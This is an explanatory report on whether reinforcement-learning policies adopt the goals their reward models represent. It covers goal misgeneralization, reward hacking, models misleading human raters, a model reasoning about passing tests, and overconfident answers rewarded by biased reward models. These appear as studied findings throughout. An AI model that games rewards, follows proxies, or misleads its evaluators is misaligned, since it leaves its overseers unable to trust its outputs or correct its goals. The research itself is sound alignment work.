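# Does a policy inherit the concepts of the pretrained model that rewards it?

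## Reward models, policies and the gap between them

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another model. Companies use these scores to train AI assistants. The assistant, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The designers use a reward model because they cannot read millions of answers themselves. They hope that if the reward model has captured their goal, the policy will end up pursuing that goal too.

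Suppose a policy answers questions about medicines, and a reward model accurately scores the answers for correctness. Nearly all the training questions have textbook answers, and on these the policy's definite answers happen to be right, while its hedged answers are muddled and wrong. Training makes the policy fluent, definite and correct. After training, somebody asks about a drug whose trials gave conflicting results. The correct answer is that nobody knows the best dose, but the policy names one. The reward model would give that answer a low score, but it is no longer being used. The policy had learned to sound confident, which earned the same rewards in training as being correct.

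The reward model represented the goal correctly here, and the policy still learned a different one. But developers often build both models from the same pretrained network, so the policy probably started with whatever grasp of correctness the reward model relies on. Some researchers argue that the policy will therefore tend to learn the goal in the same terms. This is an empirical question, and stating it properly requires some technical setup.

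### From a pretrained network to a trained policy

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers train a network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The network without its final output layer is called the backbone. Developers can turn the backbone into a policy by adding a layer that outputs a probability for each possible next word, or into a reward model by adding a layer that outputs a single number.

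To predict text well, a backbone has to detect many of its properties, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a bracket is still open, or whether a sum is wrong. A feature is a property that the network represents internally and can use in its output. A concept is a feature, or a group of features, that corresponds to something a person could name, such as "correct" or "polite". Networks can form concepts that nobody has labelled for them. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned to represent human chess concepts such as king safety.

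Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then turns the pretrained network into an assistant. *The Polite Liar* (2025) lists its stages in the order that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, made familiar. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate good example answers. Next, people look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. These comparisons serve to train the reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired contests:

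P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A. When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. For each pair, training lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the reward model ranked the pair the wrong way round. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

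The comparisons record which answer was preferred but not why. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a toy case in which an assistant infers a traveller's tastes from her past choices of flight. She dislikes stops most of all, but also night flights and high prices. Her choices are equally consistent with hating stops and liking expensive night flights. An assistant that infers the second set of tastes books her the worst flight on offer. So a reward model can learn the wrong thing from accurate data, before it is used to train a policy.

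In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards higher scores. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to that in its comparisons, and without the penalty the policy will find strange answers that score well without being good. Some recent training of reasoning models omits the penalty, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). In mathematics and programming, developers often also replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer.

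### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure described in the invented medicines case. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the experimenters then moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

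In goal misgeneralization, a policy in a new situation keeps its skills but earns little reward, and behaves as if it were pursuing some other goal. The other goal is a proxy, a property that accompanied the intended goal in training but no longer does. Langosco and colleagues make "behaves as if" precise by comparing two explanations of a run. One treats the policy as an agent with some goal, the other as a device that follows fixed local rules. If the agent explanation makes the run more probable and the reward is low, they count the run as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, where they could compute both probabilities, the probability that the policy was an agent was 0.9999 for runs in which it headed for the goal's old position and 0.07 for runs in which it got lost.

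Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also tested the agent with the coin made invisible. Its score barely changed, so the coins it did collect were ones it had bumped into on the way right. But the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would. Very little variety in the coin's position during training was enough to help. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the last fifth of the level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere.

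Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to learn a proxy, such as running right, instead of the intended goal, such as reaching the coin, when the proxy is simpler for the network to learn or gives more frequent signs of progress. That is plausible, but its predictive power is limited. In one of their mazes, an agent that had learned to seek a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and ittook the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek coloured shapes and found that the agents tended to favour shape over colour. They also found that goals from a first round of training persisted through a second round with a different goal. So which proxy a policy learns depends on which features are salient to its network and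 on its earlier training, which for a language model includes all of pretraining.

In CoinRun, two outputs of the same network learned different proxies even though they shared layers. The critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor, which picks the moves, went right. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, away from the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. A critic is not a reward model, and this network had no concepts from pretraining, so I would not apply the result directly to language models.

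### When the reward itself is at fault

The overconfident medical answer could also have arisen simply because the reward model favours confident answers, as many do. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, though to varying degrees. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatically certain ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an emphatic answer with that score would have a 94 per cent chance of being preferred to the hedged one. The people whose choices were in the data also disfavoured hedged answers, but they did not particularly favour emphatic ones.

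A policy is reward hacking when it gets high scores from a faulty reward in ways the designers did not intend. Ngo and colleagues describe a robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the human supervisors as if it were grasping the ball.

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can produce the same bad answer. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward, which is high for a hacking policy and low for a misgeneralizing one. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback used in training, which is incorrect in reward hacking. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but underspecified, meaning that it fits more than one goal.

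Real failures can be hard to classify. InstructGPT once gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store, and nobody could settle whether the cause was goal misgeneralization or faulty rewards. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization because training consisted mostly of harmless questions, where "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" earn the same rewards. But the people who compared the answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards on such questions were noisy.

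The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF with a faulty reward raised human approval of a model's programs by 14.3 per cent but barely improved their correctness. When the experimenters trained on a more accurate reward instead, correctness rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Langosco and colleagues could not make such a repair, because the reward in CoinRun was already exact. A policy learns from the scores of the things it tries in training. Two reward models that give those things the same scores will train the same policy, even if one would be much better at judging answers about conflicting drug trials. The better model makes a difference only if the designers include such questions in training, where it has to score the answers correctly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization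 via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that steers training towards situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. The method made goal misgeneralization rarer but did not eliminate it.

Language models can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice arithmetic in which every reward was correct and the right answer was always option A. When they then shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the answers right, against 82 per cent for the same model after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. A correct reward that fits two goals can therefore lead a model to learn the wrong one, but does not always do so.

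### Available, used, followed

"The policy inherited the concept" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

A concept is available if the policy represents it. A practical test, adapted from one that Shah and colleagues suggest for capabilities, is whether a little tuning can bring the concept out much faster than the policy could learn it from scratch. A concept is used if it drives the policy's choices. For example, if a policy uses the concept of correctness, changing its internal representation of whether an answer is correct would change which answer it gives. A concept is followed if the policy's choices still track it in situations unlike those in training.

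Suppose the medicines policy accurately represents which of its draft answers are correct, but ignores this and picks among them by tone. Something similar happened in the arithmetic experiment, where one Qwen2.5-3B model worked out that a juice box cost 11 − 9 = 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. Damani and colleagues found a milder version in a model trained on correctness alone. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers scored 0.72. So the model had information about its own reliability that its stated confidence did not reflect.

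That experiment is the closest real parallel to the medicines case, though it isn't a clean instance of goal misgeneralization, because the reward left out the honest confidence its designers wanted. Damani and colleagues blame the reward, which scores a lucky guess as highly as a known answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation.

A policy can also use a concept on only some inputs. The medicines policy might choose by correctness when a question looks like a textbook one and by confident tone otherwise. Tests on textbook questions would find that the policy uses correctness, but would miss its reliance on tone elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model with this kind of split. They fine-tuned it to answer sometimes as "Alice",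 who answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and sometimes as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Because they planted the split, the result shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does.

Availability is the easiest of the three to get and the weakest evidence of inheritance, because a policy may owe the concept to its own pretraining rather than to the reward model. Ngo and colleagues add that a model can understand what its designers want without adopting it as a goal, because the training algorithm selects goals by the reward they produce and by how easily the network learns them. Following is the hardest to establish. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in English and also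 followed them in French, which is encouraging. But a test in a new situation rules out only the proxies that would lead to different behavior there. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have passed any test that left the coin by the wall.

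## What a reward tells the policy

A policy can inherit from a reward model only what training passes on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses only the reward model's scores, which limits what the policy can inherit.

### One number per answer

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The policy's average reward on one prompt is

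J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient, written ∇J, which is the direction of change in the policy's weights along which J climbs fastest. The scores do not depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities move:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)

The second step holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. This step turns the sum into an average over answers generated by the policy, so the algorithm can estimate the sum from a few sampled answers.

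Subtracting the same number from all of a prompt's scores leaves the average unchanged. The probabilities always sum to one, so Σ π ∇log π is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Algorithms usually subtract the policy's average score on the prompt, because this makes the estimate less noisy. The remainder is the advantage, A, which measures how much better an answer scored than the policy's other attempts. One training step changes the weights by

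Δθ = η × average over sampled answers of A(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)

where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. Two algorithms in wide use for language models build on this step. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far one update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation.

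The gradient ∇log π(y|x) specifies which weights to change to make an answer more likely, and the algorithm computes it from the policy alone. The reward model contributes only A, which sets the size and sign of the change. Suppose a reward model marks an answer down because its second sentence contains a false claim. The update receives only a number, such as −1.3, that doesn't identify the sentence, so it makes the whole answer less likely, including the true parts. Some reward models score each step of an answer separately, but these scores still don't include the reasons for them.

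Many scores together can carry a lot of information. If the scores of ten thousand answers vary with correctness, a policy can learn from them to be correct, provided that one of its features also varies with correctness. But the policy has to learn the pattern with its own features, and it can use any feature that varies with the scores.

### What unlimited training would produce

With the KL penalty included, the objective for one prompt is

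Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x))

where π0 is the starting model. Suppose for a moment that training could set the probability of each answer freely. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

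where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that, when asked about the drug whose trials conflict, the starting model gives a dose 90 per cent of the time and answers that nobody knows 10 per cent of the time, and that the reward model scores the second answer 3 points higher. With β = 1, the odds of the second answer rise from 1:9 by a factor of e³, about 20, and its probability becomes 69 per cent. With β = 0.5, it becomes 98 per cent. This ideal policy reflects the reward model's score for every possible answer to that question, even answers that the starting model would hardly ever write.

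Two answers with equal scores keep the same relative odds they had in the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes the ideal solution as a filter. When a program only accepts or rejects answers, the filter moves probability onto the accepted ones without changing their relative odds.

Real training falls well short of this. There are 10^500 possible 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000, and training samples only a tiny fraction of them. Two reward models that agree on the sampled answers train identical policies if the runs share the same starting weights and random seed. The first batch of answers is the same in both runs, so the scores and the first update are the same, and so is every later batch. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes nothing, because the constant drops out of the advantage. Under GRPO, multiplying those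 scores by a positive constant has no effect either. Even the ideal formula does not constrain the policy on prompts that never appear in training.

Gradient steps differ from the filter even on a single prompt with unlimited samples. Li and colleagues show that when a program accepts two answers equally, the more likely one moves further ahead of the other, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. The gap stops growing only when the policy always gives accepted answers.

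### How one update moves an untested preference

The policy will do something when a user asks about conflicting trials, even if training never included such a question. Let B be any preference of the policy that can be expressed as a number, such as the log-probability of naming a dose minus the log-probability of admitting ignorance. A small change in the weights changes B by roughly ∇B · Δθ. Putting in the training step from above gives

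ΔB ≈ η × average over sampled answers of A(x, y) × k(x, y)

k(x, y) = ∇B · ∇log π(y|x)

The quantity k is the overlap of two gradients. It measures how much the weight changes that make a sampled answer more likely also raise B. If a definite textbook answer about aspirin relies on much the same weights as naming a dose for the disputed drug, the overlap is large, and rewarding the aspirin answer also makes the policy more likely to name a dose. The overlap is near zero if the two answers rely on unrelated weights, and the reward for aspirin then has almost no effect on what the policy says about the disputed drug.

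The reward model supplies A, and the policy alone supplies k. So how a lesson spreads from sampled answers to everything else depends on how the policy represents them, and the reward model's representation has no direct effect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) uses the formula to trace a judge's unstated preferences into a policy, but only as a diagnostic of the first step, because the overlaps shift during training and the AdamW optimizer rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

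### Correct against confident

A small example shows how two models with the same features can rank answers differently. Suppose the reward model and the policy share a backbone that represents whether an answer is correct and whether it sounds confident, each as +1 for yes or −1 for no. The backbone represents correctness with strength 1 and confidence with strength 3, so a correct, confident answer becomes the pair (1, 3) and a wrong, confident one becomes (−1, 3). Each model learns one weight per feature, multiplies each number in the pair by its weight, and adds the results. A feature's influence on the total is therefore its weight times its strength.

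The reward model's training data included hesitant correct answers that people preferred to confident wrong ones. The model learned a weight of 4 for correctness and 1 for confidence. These weights give correctness an influence of 4 and confidence an influence of 3, so the correct answer gets the higher reward whenever the two conflict.

The policy starts with both weights at zero, so it has no preference. Each training prompt allows two answers, one correct and confident, the other wrong and hesitant. The reward model scores them +7 and −7, which GRPO would standardize to +1 and −1. At the start, the gradient of an answer's log-probability is its pair of features. The correct answer contributes +1 × (1, 3) to the update, and the wrong one contributes −1 × (−1, −3), which is also (1, 3). With a suitable step size, the policy's weights become 1 and 3, and the influences become 1 × 1 = 1 for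 correctness and 3 × 3 = 9 for confidence. A stronger feature gains influence in two ways, because its weight grows faster and each unit of that weight has more effect.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Policy, confidence stronger | Policy, correctness stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | +7 | +10 | +10 |
| Wrong, hesitant | −7 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong, confident | −1 | +8 | −8 |
| Correct, hesitant | +1 | −8 | +8 |

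The policy now prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one by a wide margin, although its reward model would rank them the other way. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because every sample lies along the line from (−1, −3) to (1, 3), which keeps the ratio of influences at 1:9. A reward model that did rank by confidence, with influences of 1 and 9, would have scored the two training answers +10 and −10, which standardize to the same +1 and −1.

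The last column shows the result with the strengths swapped, so that the backbone represents correctness with strength 3 and confidence with strength 1. The policy follows correctness in cases that were not in its training data. The rewards were the same in both runs, and the outcome depended on which feature was more prominent in the policy.

In the next case, a share p of the training prompts pair a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one. Correctness again has strength 1, and the rewards are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Each conflict case contributes (1, −3) to the first update. The average over all prompts is (1, 3(1 − 2p)), so the influences are 1 for correctness and 9(1 − 2p) for confidence. The policy prefers the correct answer in a conflict only if 1 is greater than 9(1 − 2p), which means p is greater than 4/9. When p is above 5/9, the policy also prefers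 hesitant wrong answers to confident correct ones.

Those thresholds apply after one step. Later steps keep correcting the policy, because it soon gets the ordinary cases right and learns little more from them, while the conflict cases still produce errors. With conflicts in 30 per cent of prompts, following the exact gradient in small steps takes the probability of the correct answer in a conflict from 50 per cent down to about 30 and then steadily up. With conflicts in 10 per cent of prompts, it falls to about 2 per cent before it recovers. If training instead relied on groups of eight sampled attempts, about five in six groups for a conflict prompt would contain no correct answer at that point. All eight scores in such a group would be equal, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A modest share of conflict cases can therefore be enough, as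 the 2 per cent of relocated coins were in CoinRun, but only if the policy sometimes produces the right behaviour by chance.

The example leaves out what the policy has already learned in pretraining, which favours inheritance. If the policy already picks textbook answers by their correctness, nearly all its attempts score the same, so the advantages are close to zero and confidence has little chance to grow.

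### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) generalizes from this kind of mechanism. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded action, or in his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." This differs from how people tend to describe a trained agent, as wanting reward or at least wanting what the reward function measures.

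Turner's main illustration is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the button strengthens routines such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself. Turner asks why it would, since training strengthened its routines about trash and pressing the button serves none of them. The robot would most directly become a reward-seeker if it already chose actions because they lead to reward, since training would then strengthen that motive too.

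Turner argues that training an agent for high reward need not make it seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything, which no real agent does.

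This gives reason to doubt that a policy will learn the goal its reward model represents. On Turner's account, the scores can only build on what the policy was already computing. He adds in a footnote that networks learn more easily when they can use concepts they already have, just as someone who runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears. In the two-feature example, likewise, the stronger feature gets most of the credit.

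In 2023 Turner narrowed the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without building a model of the environment to plan with. He also withdrew his original wording, that reward strengthens the computations preceding it, because it is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He acknowledged that he had not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations, so the argument leaves open the case most relevant to this report.

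Several critics replied that specialists already knew this and that calling reward an "objective" was harmless shorthand. A more substantial reply is that Turner is right about the mechanism but wrong to recommend giving up the search for objectives that would be safe to maximize. Developers have few ways to shape what a network computes, and better rewards are among the most effective. The two-feature example supports this reply, since adding conflict cases fixes the policy only because the reward model scores them correctly.

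Another reply is that a policy-gradient method can produce a network that itself plans for reward, so the conclusion can fail even for model-free methods. The first-order formula does not rule this out. "What would score well here" is a feature like any other, and it fits the scores on every sample, including the conflict cases. Turner had dismissed the idea by asking why a robot rewarded in a blue room would not come to care about blue walls instead. The comparison is weaker for a language model, which was pretrained on a great deal of text about graders and tests and can represent what earns a high score before its training with rewards begins.

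Some critics cite language models that cheat on tests as proof that such models pursue reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner says he nearly conceded the point before remembering that his earlier essay had not been about gaming specifications. His position has merit, because a model that learned in training to special-case the tests may keep doing so out of habit, without regard for reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) makes a related distinction between behaviour that a faulty reward reinforced during training and cheating on a task set out in the prompt.

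*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) also provides evidence that correct scores can reinforce the wrong reasoning. A model became more inclined to hack after training on outcomes that were all correctly labelled. It wrote its answers under one prompt and then trained on them under another. Half of its reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass the tests. Training probably strengthened this reasoning along with the good answers. But the model learned by imitating text, which carries far more information than a score, so the result supports Turner only by analogy.

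### How much of a planted preference gets through

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) looked for a way to detect whether a company trains on its customers' private documents. In 1 per cent of their training examples, they put a marker in the document, told the model to insert an odd string of letters or symbols if it saw the marker, and made the feedback slightly favour answers that complied. For each of two tasks, they trained 50 policies with access to the documents and 50 without.

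With access to the documents, the reward model learned the quirk clearly. The marker raised its score for an answer containing the odd string by 0.48 points in the question-answering task and 0.53 points in the meeting-summary task. The policies learned the quirk only faintly. The marker raised the string's log-probability by 0.08 in the first task and 0.12 in the second, making the string about 8 and 13 per cent more likely. Chen and colleagues divide the policy's shift by the reward model's bias and report that 17 to 23 per cent of the signal reached the policy. This ratio is useful for comparing experiments, but it is not a true percentage because it divides log-probabilities by reward points.

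Chen and colleagues consider the loss consistent with the KL penalty, but the penalty was weak, with β at 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO. At β = 0.04, the formula for the penalized optimum turns a lead of 0.48 points into a shift of 0.48/0.04 = 12 in log-probability, about 150 times what the policies showed. The comparison is rough, because GRPO rescales its scores, but it suggests that the policies stopped far short of that optimum. Scarce samples are a more likely cause. They note that the policy cannot learn to favour a string it almost never writes, and the effect nearly vanished when they planted the quirk in 0.1 per cent of examples.

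The amount transmitted also varied a good deal between policies trained in the same way. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the policies trained without documents, the test flagged 67 per cent of the others in the question-answering task and missed the rest. The choice between PPO and GRPO made no significant difference. The experiment measured the loss but did not test whether a shared backbone reduces it, because it did not compare reward models built from different backbones.

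### The same errors with different effects

Li and colleagues tested the overlaps, the other half of the formula. They trained a tiny network of about 100,000 weights on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers, so that they could calculate every probability exactly. A program rewarded the correct answer to each problem and, by design, one wrong answer. In some runs the rewarded wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for many problems. All runs had the same number of reward errors.

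Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 0.128 of the probability on rewarded answers. The ideal solution would leave that share unchanged. But the share fell to 0.025 when every problem accepted a different wrong answer, and ended at 0.160 when all 64 problems accepted the same one. Accuracy was 0.974 in the first case and 0.840 in the second.

The first-order formula explains the direction. Let V be the share of the policy's answers that the program accepts, and let u be the share of problems that accept a particular wrong answer, say 37. On those problems the advantage of 37 is 1 − V, and on the others it is −V. If 37 is equally likely on every problem and the overlaps are all equal, the pushes add up to

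u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So the policy becomes more likely to answer 37 if the share of problems that accept it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. A wrong answer accepted on one problem in 64 becomes less likely, because the other 63 problems push its probability down through the shared weights. As the pass rate rises, an answer must be accepted on a larger share of problems to keep gaining probability. Li and colleagues warn that their networks violate these simplifying assumptions and that other effects are about as large, so the formula gives the direction of change but can't be used to predict where each run ends.

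To test whether sharing weights caused the dependence on u, they gave each problem its own copy of the network, starting from the same weights. The dependence disappeared. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64 problems, the copies kept an accuracy of 0.959, and that answer's share of the probability on rewarded answers fell by 0.09.

The rise from 0.025 to 0.160 is reliable as a trend, but the 0.160 figure itself is uncertain. The ten runs behind it ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, below the starting share. At the next larger step size all ten runs moved clearly upwards, and GRPO gave a similar result. The trend appeared at every step size where training was stable, but the point where suppression turned into amplification varied. The network is also very small, and Li and colleagues planted the errors in it beforehand. It remains untested whether a shared faulty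 way of reasoning spreads through a large language model as a shared wrong answer did here.

A stronger KL penalty moved the network back towards the ideal solution, which preserves the starting model's mixture of right and wrong among its accepted answers. When each problem had a different wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level. Ordinary training had been improving on that mixture, so accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

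The starting model's own mistakes also mattered. Li and colleagues took networks that made a mistake about equally often on every problem, and varied only which problems rewarded it. Sharing weights suppressed the mistake whenever any of the problems didn't reward it, even if half of them did. In the main experiment, the networks already made each mistake mostly on the problems that would reward it, so the other problems did less to suppress it.

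In a final experiment, they added both kinds of error to the rewards, the one shared by all the problems and the scattered ones, then fixed one kind at a time. Each fix removed exactly 64 wrongly accepted answers. Accuracy was 0.987 after they fixed the shared error and 0.909 after they fixed the scattered ones. A larger step size widened the gap to 38 percentage points. After either fix, the rewards looked healthy during training, at 0.973 or above.

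## How reward models and policies share a pretrained model

How training on one answer changes a policy's other answers depends on the policy's weights. A reward model can directly influence this only if its training also shapes those weights. Developers have tried arrangements ranging from two unrelated networks to a single network that acts as both policy and reward model.

| Arrangement | Weights in common at the start | Weights in common while the policy trains |
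|---|---|---|
| Different models | None | None |
| Shared start | All except the output layer | None |
| Shared trunk | All except the output layers | All except the output layers |
| One model in both roles | All, or nearly all | All, or nearly all |
| No separate reward model | There is only one network | There is only one network |

### Different models

OpenAI trained the largest InstructGPT policy, with 175 billion weights, on scores from a reward model with 6 billion. A small reward model takes less compute to run, but its layers differ in size from the policy's, so the two can't share weights. Both may represent whether an answer is correct, but they would have learned to do so separately.

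An early OpenAI experiment shows that training can work when the reward model and the policy don't share a pretrained model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 continue passages from books and rewarded it for positive sentiment. A separate six-layer network, which they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, scored the continuations. GPT-2 learned to write continuations that this network scored highly. It received only the scores, so it must have used its own features to do this.

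A policy can therefore learn to use a concept that an unrelated reward model also has, but nothing in the setup makes their versions of the concept match.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies on human comparisons. People preferred continuations from one of these policies to those from the policy trained on the review classifier 77 per cent of the time. This comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the classifier had learned the tone of product reviews, while the people were judging the mood of a story.

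### A shared start

For the policies trained on human comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from the same GPT-2 as the policy. The two networks started out identical below the output layer, and training then changed each separately.

In the summarization experiments, the reward model was retrained 19 times as the policy improved, each time starting from the original GPT-2 rather than the current policy. Its training data included people's choices among the policy's latest summaries, but its weights contained nothing the policy had learned.

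Developers can also split the reward model and the policy later in training. For example, the reward model in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) started from a copy of Llama-7B that had already been supervised fine-tuned.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, explains that starting both models from the same pretrained model means the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. A mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are invented statements presented as fact. Suppose the policy has learned an obscure date and the reward model hasn't. The reward model can't tell the right date from an invented one, so it may favour whichever answer reads better. The opposite mismatch is also harmful, because if only the reward model has learned the date, the policy earns rewards for lucky guesses and learns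 to guess.

This argument concerns what the two models know and leaves open how either uses that knowledge. Meta, for example, trained one reward model mainly for helpfulness and another mainly for safety. On helpfulness comparisons where people had marked one answer as significantly better, the helpfulness model picked that answer 81 per cent of the time and the safety model 65 per cent. On the corresponding safety comparisons, the safety model picked the preferred answer 94 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 90 per cent. Both models had the architecture of Meta's pretrained language models, but they learned different criteria from different comparisons. A policy that starts from the same weights as its reward model can likewise end up with different criteria, because it is also trained on different data.

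When a reward model and a policy start from the same pretrained model, that is good evidence that a concept is available to both. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a 774-million-parameter reward model for positive sentiment or for vivid description. People preferred the resulting policies to the original GPT-2 in 88 per cent of cases for sentiment and 86 per cent for description, and using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. Because so few examples could hardly teach a network what cheerful prose is, GPT-2 had probably learned most of that in pretraining. The policy started from the same GPT-2, so it had the same knowledge before it received any reward.

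It is less certain whether the policy uses the concept, and the policy's starting point affects the outcome. In the summarization experiments, the people comparing summaries had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying. Policies trained directly from GPT-2 learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 per cent of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98 per cent in their summaries of news articles. For policies first trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were 6 and 30 per cent.

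Copying is an easy way to write an accurate summary. In samples of 30, the copying policies wrote 26 accurate summaries of Reddit posts and 29 of news articles, compared with 11 and 20 for the policies that were first trained to imitate people. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so the rewards may have strengthened an existing behavior. The comparison is imperfect because each policy's reward model also learned from that policy's summaries, but it fits the earlier argument that rewards build on what the policy already does.

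### A shared trunk

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to keep the reward model and the policy in one network throughout training, with two output layers on a shared trunk. They hoped the reward model would improve along with the policy and stay strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. They tried several times but could not make this work.

The problem was that the reward model had at most 60,000 human labels, while the policy had 2 million training episodes, or about 33 per label. If the shared network trained on each label only once, the policy's updates would overwhelm what it had learned about rewards. If it trained on the labels many times to keep up, it would overfit to them. The separately trained reward model made only one pass through the labels to avoid this overfitting.

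Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, avoided the imbalance by doing the joint training before reinforcement learning. They wanted to save memory, since standard PPO keeps four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model but, like the reward model, passes only numbers to the policy.

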